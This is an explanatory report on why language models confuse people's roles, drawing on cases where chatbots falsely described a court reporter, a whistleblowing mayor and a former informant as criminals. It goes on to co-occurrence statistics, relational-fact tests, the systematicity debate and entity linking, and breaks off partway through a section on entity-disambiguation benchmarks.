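# Co-occurrence and Relational Structure in Language Models' Beliefs about People

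## A court reporter mistaken for a criminal, and what the question is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, learn from very large collections of text, much of it about people. From this text, a model may learn an association, which links a person's name to a topic or word without specifying how the two are related. It may also learn a relational fact, which specifies how things are related and which role each one fills, such as who reported on a trial and who stood trial. The difference is easy to overlook when a chatbot's answers are correct, and the best-known examples of it are answers that were badly wrong.

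### The cases

Martin Bernklau worked for years as a court reporter around Tübingen, in south-western Germany. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot to see how it would describe the articles on his culture blog. The answers falsely described him as a child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster who preyed on widows, according to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024). The descriptions fitted defendants in cases he had covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

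One of Copilot's answers described "a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau" who had confessed in court to abusing children and was ashamed and remorseful. With a different name, the sentence could have come from a local newspaper's court report. Copilot also gave Bernklau's full address, his telephone number and, on request, directions to his home. A system can make this kind of error by merging two people who share a name, but these details show that at least part of the answer concerned the right man.

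Bernklau told The Register of two further errors. Copilot had picked up a play about the mass murderer Fritz Haarmann from his blog and named him as its author. He then tested Copilot with the name and town of a criminal judge he knew. He said it presented the judge as the offender in a case the judge had decided a few weeks earlier, in which a psychotherapist was convicted of sexual abuse. Both stories rest on Bernklau's word. If they are accurate, the problem was not limited to him or to reporters.

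He got little redress. By his account, Microsoft promised Bavaria's data protection officer that it would delete the false content, but the deletion lasted only three days, and later Copilot seemed to block his name entirely. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to press charges because no real person had written the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. His attempt at legal action initially failed, according to *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, May 2026).

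ChatGPT had made a similar error a year before Copilot did. *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, north-west of Melbourne, learned from constituents that the chatbot described him as having served time in prison for bribery. The bribery was real and involved Note Printing Australia, an offshoot of the country's central bank, between 1999 and 2004. Hood worked there, but he was the whistleblower. His lawyers say that he alerted the authorities to the bribes and was never charged, and Wilding (2024) notes that the Victorian Supreme Court commended his courage. By February 2024, ChatGPT 4.0 had stopped giving the false answer, and Hood had backed away from suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A case against an American corporation would have been hard to fight, and he would have had to prove that a sizeable audience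 saw the answer.

*Keene v. Google* is still before an American court. James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work inside prison as an FBI informant and gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was later convicted, Keene's own conviction was expunged, and his story became a memoir and an Apple TV series, *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, described him as "serving a life sentence without parole for the murders of three women". He is not serving any such sentence. Ordinary searches such as "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" allegedly triggered the description.

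On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let the defamation claim proceed on the three Overviews in the complaint that concerned the life sentence. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the decision at length. The fourth Overview stated that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is much closer to his 1997 guilty plea. A judge at this stage must assume the complaint's factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish what the Overviews contained. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog post based on the court docket. It alleges that an Overview repeated the life sentence in June 2026, and that others in July and September called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene denies in the complaint that he ever sold guns.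 Google had not responded to the amended complaint as of 15 October, and the allegations remain unproven.

### The shape of the error, and its unknown cause

The name and the topic are right in all of these cases, and the relation between them is wrong. Bernklau does have to do with abuse trials, and Hood with the bribery at Note Printing Australia. Keene's life story does contain a prison and a suspected serial killer. A bare list of keywords for each man would have been accurate. The trouble starts when a sentence has to place him somewhere in the story, and the output puts him in the offender's place. (For Keene this reading needs an extra step: the murders and the life sentence most probably come from text about Hall, but nobody has confirmed that.)

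In many other false accusations, the model invents the involvement as well as the role. Simon Thorne, who teaches computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, discusses one in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, it produced a false claim that Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about guns, had defrauded the foundation and embezzled its funds. Walters had no part in that lawsuit and had never worked for the foundation. (Thorne writes that Walters won his own suit against OpenAI, but the court ruled for the company in 2025.) ASIS International reports that an AI Overview likewise tied two Munich publishing companies to fraudulent schemes they had no connection to. Bernklau and Hood really were involved in the events they were asked about, so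 their cases isolate the relation well.

Thorne attributes Bernklau's case to word statistics. A language model learns from its training text how likely words are to appear together, and Bernklau's name appeared as the byline on years of stories about abuse and fraud, so the words most likely to follow his name are words about those crimes. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference, and Thorne himself writes that the articles must "presumably" have been in the training text. Co-occurrence also doesn't explain why the answer made Bernklau the defendant rather than just using the vocabulary of crime, since the same articles must have put his name next to the ordinary signs of authorship just as regularly.

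There is also good reason to doubt the explanation's assumption that the mistake came from what the model learned in training. Copilot and AI Overviews can search the web and give the pages they find to a model, which writes an answer from them. Copilot's model may therefore have been given one of Bernklau's own articles, with his byline, and mixed up the people in it. His test with the judge supports this. Training text stops at a cut-off date, usually months before a model's public release, so a judgment only a few weeks old most probably reached Copilot through a search. Google's spokesperson Wendy Manton, whom Search Engine Journal quotes in its coverage of another person's lawsuit, likewise said that AI Overviews sometimes misinterpret web content.

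Still, the fact that a product searched the web does not prove that it misread what it found. The Overviews about Keene allegedly cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements. When The Decoder later asked Copilot about Bernklau, the answer correctly described the controversy, apparently from a German broadcaster's report, but the citations included videos of the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the national anthem. The link under a sentence is evidently a poor guide to where the sentence came from. When The Register's reporter tested a product on his own articles, the first attempt returned headlines that do not exist, on topics he had covered, and the second returned real articles with links. The product had apparently answered the same question first without a search and then with one.

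Hood's case is the most likely of the three to reflect what a model had learned in training, because in early 2023 ChatGPT answered most users without web access. But the exact wording of the constituents' questions is unknown, and a leading question can produce a false answer.

No company has published an internal cause for any of these errors. Microsoft told The Register that it had investigated and taken action. According to Keene's complaint, Google apologised for an "unknown error" of its AI platform. The cases also don't show how often such errors happen, because correct descriptions don't make the news. They are good reasons to ask what models learn about people, but answering that question takes controlled experiments on models whose internals researchers can examine. Describing those experiments requires some vocabulary.

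### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Many common words are a single token, while a rare surname such as Bernklau usually breaks into several. The model therefore has no ready-made unit for a person and has to assemble a representation of one from a series of tokens.

Training consists of prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program then compares this with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty:

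loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms); if it gives 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

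That formula has no term for people or relations. In an invented example, a reporter named Anna Berg covered a fraud trial. A model that has only linked her name to fraud will predict her articles quite well, because words like "court" and "verdict" are more likely after her name. It will do badly at a few tokens, such as the name after "the judge sentenced", where a model that has learned who stood trial incurs a smaller penalty. Training thus rewards both kinds of learning, each to the extent that it improves prediction, and the objective alone doesn't show which of them a given model has acquired. Thorne is right that models learn by predicting words, but it does not follow that they "do not possess actual knowledge".

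Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024 with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one token and one layer is an activation. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things to an activation h:

h′ = h + attention(h and the activations at earlier tokens)

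h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every earlier token and adds in a mixture of their information according to those weights. The information that Berg is a reporter can reach a later "she" only through attention. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small network that transforms the information at each token separately and adds the result to what is already there. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, the activation at "Berg" in "Anna Berg reported on the fraud trial" cannot contain what she did. Any information about her role that the model derives from this sentence must be in the activations at later tokens.

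A model's knowledge about a person can come from two places. A stored fact is held in the weights after training, and the model can produce it from a question alone. A fact in context is in the text the model is currently reading, such as a document the user has pasted in, an earlier turn of the conversation, or a web page that a search has fetched. The two can disagree. A model might have stored the fact that Berg is a reporter while it reads a page calling her a fraudster, or the reverse. The model may get a stored fact wrong because the training text rarely mentioned it, and a fact in context wrong because it mixed up the people in a passage. A chatbot with web search blends both kinds of fact in one answer, which makes Bernklau's case hard to diagnose from outside.

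Researchers often write a relational fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Anna Berg, reported on, the fraud trial). This notation makes the errors above easy to state. Changing only the relation gives (Anna Berg, was the defendant in, the fraud trial), which is the kind of error made about Bernklau. An association amounts to a triple without the relation. Order also matters. The triples (the judge, convicted, the therapist) and (the therapist, convicted, the judge) have the same parts but swap the roles that linguists call agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted upon). Triples are crude because they have no natural place for dates, doubt, or the difference between a conviction and an allegation, all of which matter a great deal to the people concerned.

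Two techniques for looking inside a model recur throughout the research. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers might collect activations from a thousand sentences, half about reporters and half about defendants, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain something that separates the two groups, which could be the role or just a word that happens to accompany it. Even if the activations do encode the role, the model may not use that information.

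Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the model on two texts, say one in which Berg reports on the trial and one in which she is the defendant. They then rerun the first text, replacing the activation at a chosen token and layer with the one from the second text, or shifting it in that direction. If the model now answers that Berg stood trial, the patched activation carried information that affects the answer. If the answer doesn't change, that activation had no effect on its own, though other parts of the model may have carried the same information in parallel. Both techniques require access to a model's internals, which is one reason so much of the detailed evidence comes from fairly small open models.

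### What "believe" means

In this report, a model believes something about a person if it has a stable tendency to answer and reason as if that thing were true. This definition leaves open whether language models have subjective experience.

Stability is the hardest part of this definition to meet. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so one answer shows only that the model gave that answer some probability. If a model believes that Berg reported on the trial, it should give compatible answers when the question is reworded, and it should draw the obvious consequences, for example that she was free to go home after the verdict. Belief in this sense comes in degrees. A model that makes Berg the reporter in nine answers out of ten holds the belief more strongly than one that does so in six. If a model is instructed to write a crime story with Berg as the villain, the story is little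 evidence of what the model believes about her.

The tendency also has to belong to the model itself, and a commercial chatbot includes other software around the model. According to Nieman Lab, Microsoft engineered an automatic response to questions about Bernklau's case, and at some point his name seemed to produce nothing at all. A filter like this changes what users see without changing the model's weights. heise online pointed out that, by OpenAI's own account, such blocking affects everything about the person and not only the false statement. The improvement that Wilding reported in Hood's case is also hard to interpret, because a newer model may have learned that Hood was the whistleblower, or someone may have added a rule about his name.

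A model can also be consistent about the topic but inconsistent about a person's role in it. Suppose it mentions the fraud trial whenever Berg's name appears, but describes her as a reporter covering the trial in one answer and as a defendant in the next. It firmly associates her with the trial but has no belief about her role. You can't distinguish this model from one that has learned her role by looking at a single correct answer. You need questions that keep the names and topic fixed while changing the relation.

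## Telling an association from a relational fact

### What word counts contain

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, such as a sentence or an article. Raw counts mostly reflect how common each word is, so linguists often use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead. It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

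PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Here P(x) is the share of articles that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A PMI of zero means that x and y appear together exactly as often as they would by chance, and each additional bit doubles that rate.

Suppose a newspaper archive holds 100 articles. Ten mention fraud, ten carry the name of the reporter Anna Berg, and eight do both. We would expect one article to do both by chance (a tenth of a tenth of 100), so the pair appears eight times as often as expected, and its PMI is log₂ 8, or 3.0 bits. The defendant, Paul Lang, appears in only one article, which mentions fraud. We would expect a tenth of an article by chance, so the ratio is ten and the PMI is about 3.3 bits.

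| Name | Articles with the name | Of these, mention fraud | PMI with "fraud" | P(fraud), given the name | P(name), given fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | 10 | 8 | 3.0 bits | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Paul Lang | 1 | 1 | 3.3 bits | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Lang's small lead does not reflect his guilt. If his name also appeared in a report on a garden show, his PMI would drop to 2.3 bits, below Berg's, but he would be just as guilty. And if Berg had committed the frauds and Lang had written one of the articles about them, every number in the table would stay the same, as long as the same names appeared in the same articles.

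PMI is symmetric, but the probabilities in the last two columns are not. P(fraud | Lang) is 1, because Lang's only article mentions fraud. P(Lang | fraud) is 0.1, because he appears in one of the ten fraud articles. A system that had only these exact counts would always link Lang's name to fraud, but would rarely produce his name when asked for one that goes with fraud. So a forward question and its reverse can differ in difficulty, regardless of understanding, because one has a single candidate answer and the other has several.

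The counts also lead to conflicting answers about who committed the fraud. A system that uses conditional probability picks Berg, whose name is on eight of the ten articles, while one that uses PMI picks Lang by a narrow margin. Lang is the correct answer, but PMI favors him only because his name is rare.

### Which statistics can carry roles

A language model can learn who did what from statistics, because who fills which role is itself a regularity in text, though only some statistics capture it.

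Unordered word pairs record that Berg and fraud go together, but not how they are related. A list of the concepts active inside a model has a similar gap. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that "kill" and "humans" could belong to an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

Adding a relation word to the count helps somewhat. Berg, fraud and "reported" might appear together often, while Berg, fraud and "pleaded guilty" rarely do. But an ordinary court report contains the reporter's name, the defendant's name and both verbs, so it is still easy to confuse the two people. When either person could have acted on the other, the counts can't show which one did, because "Lang sued Berg" and "Berg sued Lang" contain the same three words.

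Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, use a definition that includes the relation. A set of passages has statistical co-occurrence, in their sense, if the true object appears with the subject and the relation word more often than any rival does. "The capital city of France is Paris" qualifies. They contrast it with a short passage that colours London red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then adds that the capital city of France is coloured green. Paris appears with France no more often there than London or Rome does, so the counts can't single it out, yet a reader can work out the answer. (What they call a "factual association" is a relational fact, which makes their title less paradoxical than it sounds.)

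Statistics that are sensitive to word order and syntax can indicate who did what to whom. For example, the name that follows "the judge sentenced" is usually that of the person sentenced. Word order alone is not quite enough, since Lang comes first in both "Lang sued Berg" and "Lang was sued by Berg", but a statistic that also includes "was" and "by" can distinguish them. A language model can learn such statistics through next-token prediction.

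It therefore matters which statistics a model has learned and how general they are. It might have learned separately that Lang's name follows "sentenced" and that Berg's follows "by", or it might have learned a pattern that assigns roles to any name in those positions. Only the general pattern helps with people who are new to the model.

### Five tests and how they mislead

Zhang and colleagues note that a model can answer simple questions by predicting words that co-occur with those in the question. A better test varies something that the association does not determine.

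**Swapped roles.** The model reads "Lang sued Berg" and answers who sued whom, then does the same for "Berg sued Lang". With only the unordered words to go on, it has to treat both sentences alike, so it gets one right and one wrong. That is a score of 50% if the researchers count single answers, and zero if they give credit only for getting both right. (A model that guesses at random will still get both right a quarter of the time.)

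The nouns alone can reveal the roles. A model that has learned only that judges convict people will do well on "the judge convicted the therapist". It may fail on "the therapist convicted the judge" because it treats the sentence as a mistake, even if it encoded the word order. A model can also pass by always taking the first name as the agent, unless some of the sentences are passive. Swapping the names tests nothing for relations such as "met" or "married", which hold in both directions.

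**A different relation between the same pair.** This test suits the errors about Bernklau and Hood. We can ask the model whether Berg reported on the fraud trial, whether she stood trial in it, and whether she testified. A model that has only linked her to the trial should be about equally likely to say yes to each question.

The model may still get the answers right through a chain of associations. Berg's name is associated with "newspaper", and "newspaper" with "reported", so the model can infer that she reported on the trial without having learned anything about it. Testing the model on people whose role in an event differs from their usual one, such as a reporter who once stood trial, exposes this shortcut. A developer may also have trained a chatbot to avoid accusing named people of crimes. Such a chatbot will correctly deny that Berg was the defendant but may wrongly deny that Lang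 was, so the test needs to include real defendants as well as bystanders.

**Negation.** Zhang and colleagues measure this with two ratios. For a subject h, a relation r, the true object t and a random alternative t′ of the same type:

comparison ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t′ | r, h)

negation ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t | not r, h)

A model that has learned only co-occurrence should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1. Suppose that after "The defendant in the fraud trial was" a model gives Lang a probability of 0.30 and some other name 0.01. The comparison ratio is 30, which could be mistaken for knowledge that Lang was the defendant. If the model still gives Lang 0.28 after "was not", the negation ratio is only 1.07. Llama 3 and Gemma models showed this pattern in 2024 after Zhang and colleagues trained them on plain statements of invented facts.

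The negation ratio needs a baseline. "Not" makes many other continuations likely ("not present", "not convicted"), so it may lower the probability of every name. If every name's probability halves, the ratio is 2 even for a person the model has no information about. The ratio can also be too low, because writers mostly deny things that somebody might have believed, so a name strongly linked to the trial can remain a natural continuation after "not". A model may also have learned who the defendant was but process the negation incorrectly. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe negation as a very stringent test in research on children's reasoning, because it is harder to process than operators such as "and".

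A **reversal** test asks about the same fact from both ends, with questions such as "What did Paul Lang stand trial for?" and "Who stood trial for the fraud?" Swapping roles, by contrast, produces a different fact. A model that has only associations may do well on the first question but answer "Berg" to the second, because her name appears most often in the articles about the fraud.

This is the weakest of the five tests, whether a model passes or fails. A model that has learned only a two-way association can pass when there is only one plausible name. A model may fail because of the base rates in the table above or the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other. Researchers can reduce the effect of base rates by offering equally common candidates in both directions, or by measuring how far the question raises the probability of the answer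 above its usual level. In the archive, Lang's name and fraud each make the other ten times as likely, even though the probability of fraud given Lang's name is 1 and the probability of Lang's name given fraud is 0.1.

**Combination with a second fact.** Suppose the model also learns that the defendant in the fraud trial is the mayor's brother. It follows that Lang is the mayor's brother and that Berg is not. A model that has only associations now links the mayor to everyone connected with the trial, and has no basis for choosing between Lang and Berg. Zhang and colleagues use an invented country, Andoria. Its capital is Copperton, Copperton is famous for its lion, and the model has to say which animal Andoria's capital is famous for.

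Invented names are useful because no existing text connects the two ends of the chain. With real people, a newspaper has often already printed the conclusion ("Lang, the mayor's brother"), and the model can repeat it without combining any facts. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned both facts but be unable to combine them without writing out the step in between. An experiment should therefore test each fact alone first and report whether the model could reason in writing.

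It makes sense to use several tests because they are open to different shortcuts. Occupational stereotypes can help a model on a test that changes the relation, but not on "Lang sued Berg". A rule about word order helps with that active sentence but not with negation.

### The systematicity argument

These tests check particular facts and sentences. An older argument concerns whether a neural network has any reason to handle such cases in general. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple connected units. Today's language models descend from those networks. The argument is as follows, with "Mary" in place of their "the girl".

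1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they find it in language as well as in thought.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it. A tourist with a phrase book can memorise one sentence and have no idea how to say the other, but native speakers never know their language in that way.
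3. To think a thought is to be in a state that represents it. Connectionists accept this premise.
4. The explanation of systematicity is that the two representations have the same parts (John, Mary and loving) in different arrangements, and that each part means roughly the same thing in both.
5. Representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. The state for "John loves Mary" causes other states and has other states as causes, but it doesn't contain a state for John. A network could therefore have it and lack the state for "Mary loves John".
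6. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought. At most, a network could be the machinery on which a system of structured symbols runs.

The argument covers what a mind can represent but not what it believes. You can understand both sentences and believe only that John loves Mary. Likewise, a fully systematic language model could represent Berg equally well as reporter or defendant and still have stored the wrong role. A model needs systematicity to get relational facts right in general, but systematicity doesn't guarantee that any particular fact is correct.

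Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider a cheap way to add roles, which is to give the network one feature for each combination of person and role. "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, which does differ from the set for "Mary loves John". The trouble starts with a second event. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

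and so does the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Nothing in the set ties Mary to the loving and not to the hating. Court reports are full of passages like this, with several people acting on several others. One could add a feature for "agent of a loving of Mary" and so on, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. Even those features would not separate "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from the same sentence with the cause and effect exchanged. There is also no reason why a network with a John-agent feature should have a John-patient feature, so the systematicity is still unexplained.

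Critics have attacked the premises at several points. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves admit exceptions for idioms, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help you understand "kicked the bucket". They also extend the claim to animals, making what they present as an empirical bet that no creature can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square. Premise 4 is the most open to challenge because it rests partly on the lack of a rival explanation. They write that "there don't seem to be any others on offer".

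### Smolensky's reply: binding with numbers

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposes a way to build structured representations from patterns of activity alone. He says the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He splits a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them, and gives each role and filler its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, he takes their tensor product (written ⊗), which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

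A small example shows how this works. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). For "John loves Mary", leaving out the verb:

- John ⊗ agent has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0).
- Mary ⊗ patient has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1).
- Their sum has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1).

| Sentence | Sum of the two name vectors | Sum of the bindings: first row | Second row |
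|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

Adding the names alone gives (4, 3) for both sentences, which is the vector version of an unordered word pair, but the sums of the bindings differ. We can find the agent by multiplying each row by the agent vector, number by number, and adding up the results. For the first sentence, the row (1, 3) gives 1 and the row (2, 1) gives 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is John. The same operation on the second sentence gives (3, 1), which is Mary.

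With these role vectors, the method stores each name in its own column. But Smolensky's scheme also works when the roles overlap. If the patient vector is instead (0.6, 0.8), which points partly in the same direction as the agent vector, "John loves Mary" has the rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). Reading out the agent as before gives (2.8, 2.6), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. Smolensky calls this contamination "intrusion." For role vectors of equal length, its size is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. He also proves that exact recovery is possible if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In this example, reading with (1, −0.75) instead of the agent vector gives exactly (1, 2). A network could therefore store both roles correctly and still confuse two people if it reads them out without correcting for the overlap.

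The scheme can also handle the example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally, because a role can itself be a tensor product. Binding "loves" to "agent" produces a role for the person who loves, which separates the loving from the hating without a designer having to invent a feature for that role. If both events involve loving, however, swapping the pairs still gives the same grid, so the representation needs another marker for each event.

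Bindings are large because the length of each one is the product of the lengths of its two vectors. Binding a name vector as long as one of Llama 3 8B's activations (4,096 numbers) to a role vector of the same length takes almost 17 million numbers. A complete tensor product would fit in a single activation if the name and role vectors had 64 numbers each. Language models may well bind names to roles in some other way, but the construction proves that a list of numbers can store who did what to whom in a form that simple arithmetic can recover.

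### Does structure need literal parts?

Fodor rejected this answer. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes his 1990 reply, written with the philosopher Brian McLaughlin. They held that a true constituent is present whenever the whole is present, as the word "Mary" is whenever someone writes "John loves Mary". The vector (3, 1) is not literally present in the summed grid, so on their view it can't cause anything, and no process can be sensitive to it. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, compared the proposal to the offer of a free lunch, because it lets structure explain behaviour without giving it a causal role.

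The numerical example makes the strong form of the claim about causes hard to accept. Multiplying the grid by the agent vector gives John for one sentence and Mary for the other. A later layer of a network can do this multiplication, and its output then depends on who fills the role, even though the grid contains no separate copy of the name. Aydede treats the matter as an open empirical question, but argues that the answer does not affect how the network should be classified. If a network has representations with combinatorial structure and processes that respond to that structure, it meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition of a language of thought, however it stores the parts. On this reading, Smolensky's networks, if they work, are a new kind of symbol system rather than an alternative to symbol systems.

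Another objection remains. Smolensky explains how a network can be systematic but not why it must be, because neural networks in general don't have to use tensor products. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, consider this the central point of the original challenge. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stored them as a list of four unanalysed items would behave perfectly systematically, but the list would not explain why a system that has aRb should also have bRa.

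Goodale and Mascarenhas also dispute the best-known claim that a modern network has met the challenge. In 2023 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many tiny invented languages. Some words in each language stood for coloured discs, and others for operations such as "repeat the previous disc three times". The network saw one disc word only on its own and then had to combine it with an operation. Lake and Baroni reported that it matched human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it did poorly on rules even slightly outside its training range and behaved unsystematically on many problems within that range.

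Lake also co-wrote the most direct recent case for the other side, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). Griffiths, Lake and colleagues concede that new architectures alone do not produce systematicity, even with perfectly systematic training data. But they argue that scale and the right kind of practice have brought networks close to human systematicity. Large language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, and talking to one doesn't suggest a mind that understands "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". They also weaken premise 1 by pointing out that people are imperfectly systematic themselves, since their existing beliefs distort their judgement of whether an argument is valid. They still find a gap, because a change of capitalisation or a misspelling can alter a language model's response, and models that handle images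 sometimes attach a property to the wrong object.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Griffiths and colleagues compare what networks do with what people do, while Goodale and Mascarenhas also ask why the abilities must come together. Whether a chatbot will describe a reporter correctly depends mainly on what it does. The list of four sentences still matters in practice, though, because a list and a structured system behave identically only until a new name appears. Adding a third name, c, makes nine sentences possible. The list then needs five new entries, while the structured system needs only the name. A language model constantly gets names it has never seen, so it can't rely on a list alone, although a list could still account for some of what it produces about people who appear often in the training text. An experiment that uses only famous people may therefore fail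 to distinguish a list from a structured system.

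## Which person a name refers to

The triple (Anna Berg, reported on, the fraud trial) has a person as its subject, but the text a model learns from contains only her name. Several people may be called Anna Berg, and each may also appear as "Berg", "the reporter" or "she". The person is an entity, and each stretch of text that refers to her is a mention. A model that stored its facts under the string "Anna Berg" would combine facts about everyone with that name and miss facts stated only about "the reporter". It could identify the relation in every sentence correctly and still form false beliefs about a person.

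Getting from the letters to the person takes three abilities:

- **Familiarity:** the model registers that it has met the name before.
- **Identification:** it settles which bearer of the name a text is about. "Michael Jordan" is familiar, but in an article on machine learning it probably means the scientist and not the basketball player.
- **Tracking:** it follows that person through later pronouns and descriptions.

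A model can have one of these without the others. It can also fail earlier, by not recognising that a word is a person's name. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, GPT models classified the surname Adomite, which is close to the mineral adamite, as a substance. The models' detection rates were 20–40% lower for these names than for common American first names, though newer models generally missed fewer of them. Some of the errors are understandable because the test sentences were written to suit a thing as well as a person, but a reader would rarely mistake a familiar surname like "Williams" for a thing in the same sentences.

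### How entity linking works

Entity linking means deciding which known entity a mention refers to. Programs did this long before chatbots, usually with Wikipedia as the list of known entities, and their steps are easy to see.

1. The program finds a mention, such as "Anna Berg", and looks up candidates, which are the entities that the name could refer to.
2. It gives each candidate a prior probability, which is how often the name refers to that candidate in general. The number of Wikipedia links that lead to a candidate's page is a common stand-in.
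3. It compares the words around the mention with what it has on each candidate.
4. It combines the prior with the context and picks the candidate with the highest score.

Real systems mostly learn how to combine the two, but Bayes' rule shows the logic:

P(bearer | name, context) ∝ P(bearer | name) × P(context | bearer)

Suppose that 95% of mentions of "Anna Berg" refer to an Olympic swimmer and 5% to our court reporter. A sentence with the name also mentions a courtroom, which is ten times as likely in a text about the reporter as in one about the swimmer. The swimmer's score is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and the reporter's is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the program still picks the swimmer, giving her a probability of about 66%. The context would have to favour the reporter by more than 19 to 1 to reverse the choice.

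The arithmetic is correct, and the swimmer is the better guess if the context really is no stronger than that. But a program can do very well on average while ignoring the context. One that always picks the swimmer is right 95% of the time, but wrong whenever the name refers to the reporter. Such programs score well on test sets drawn from ordinary news articles, because most of the mentions in them refer to the better-known bearer of the name.

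### Famous and obscure namesakes

Researchers built two test sets in 2021 to expose the problem. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced AmbER, which includes 2,093 groups of people who share a name. Each question contains enough information to identify which person it is about. For example, "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" and "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" are about two different men, the second of whom played the trombone. The researchers checked whether a search system put the right person's Wikipedia page at the top of its results.

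Bootleg, the best system on questions about people, did this for 77.1% of questions about the most famous person with a given name and 59.1% of those about the others. A simple word-matching method scored 28.2% and 7.3%. Bootleg ranked a namesake's page above the right one in 3.7% of questions about famous people and 28.7% of those about obscure namesakes. In a small user study, participants choosing among three pages always picked the right one for questions about people, so the questions were fair.

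When Chen and colleagues gave the right page to a program that extracts answers, the gap in accuracy between famous and obscure people became fairly small, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong page. This matters for chatbots that search the web, because they can read a page perfectly and still give the user facts about somebody else.

Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) introduced the other test set, ShadowLink, in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*. In their terms, one entity overshadows another if the two share a name and the first is more common. For each of 904 names, their main test pairs a well-known entity with a lesser-known one and includes a short text about each, typically a sentence. The entities include places and works as well as people. Systems are measured by F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's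 links that are correct with the share of all mentions that it links correctly.

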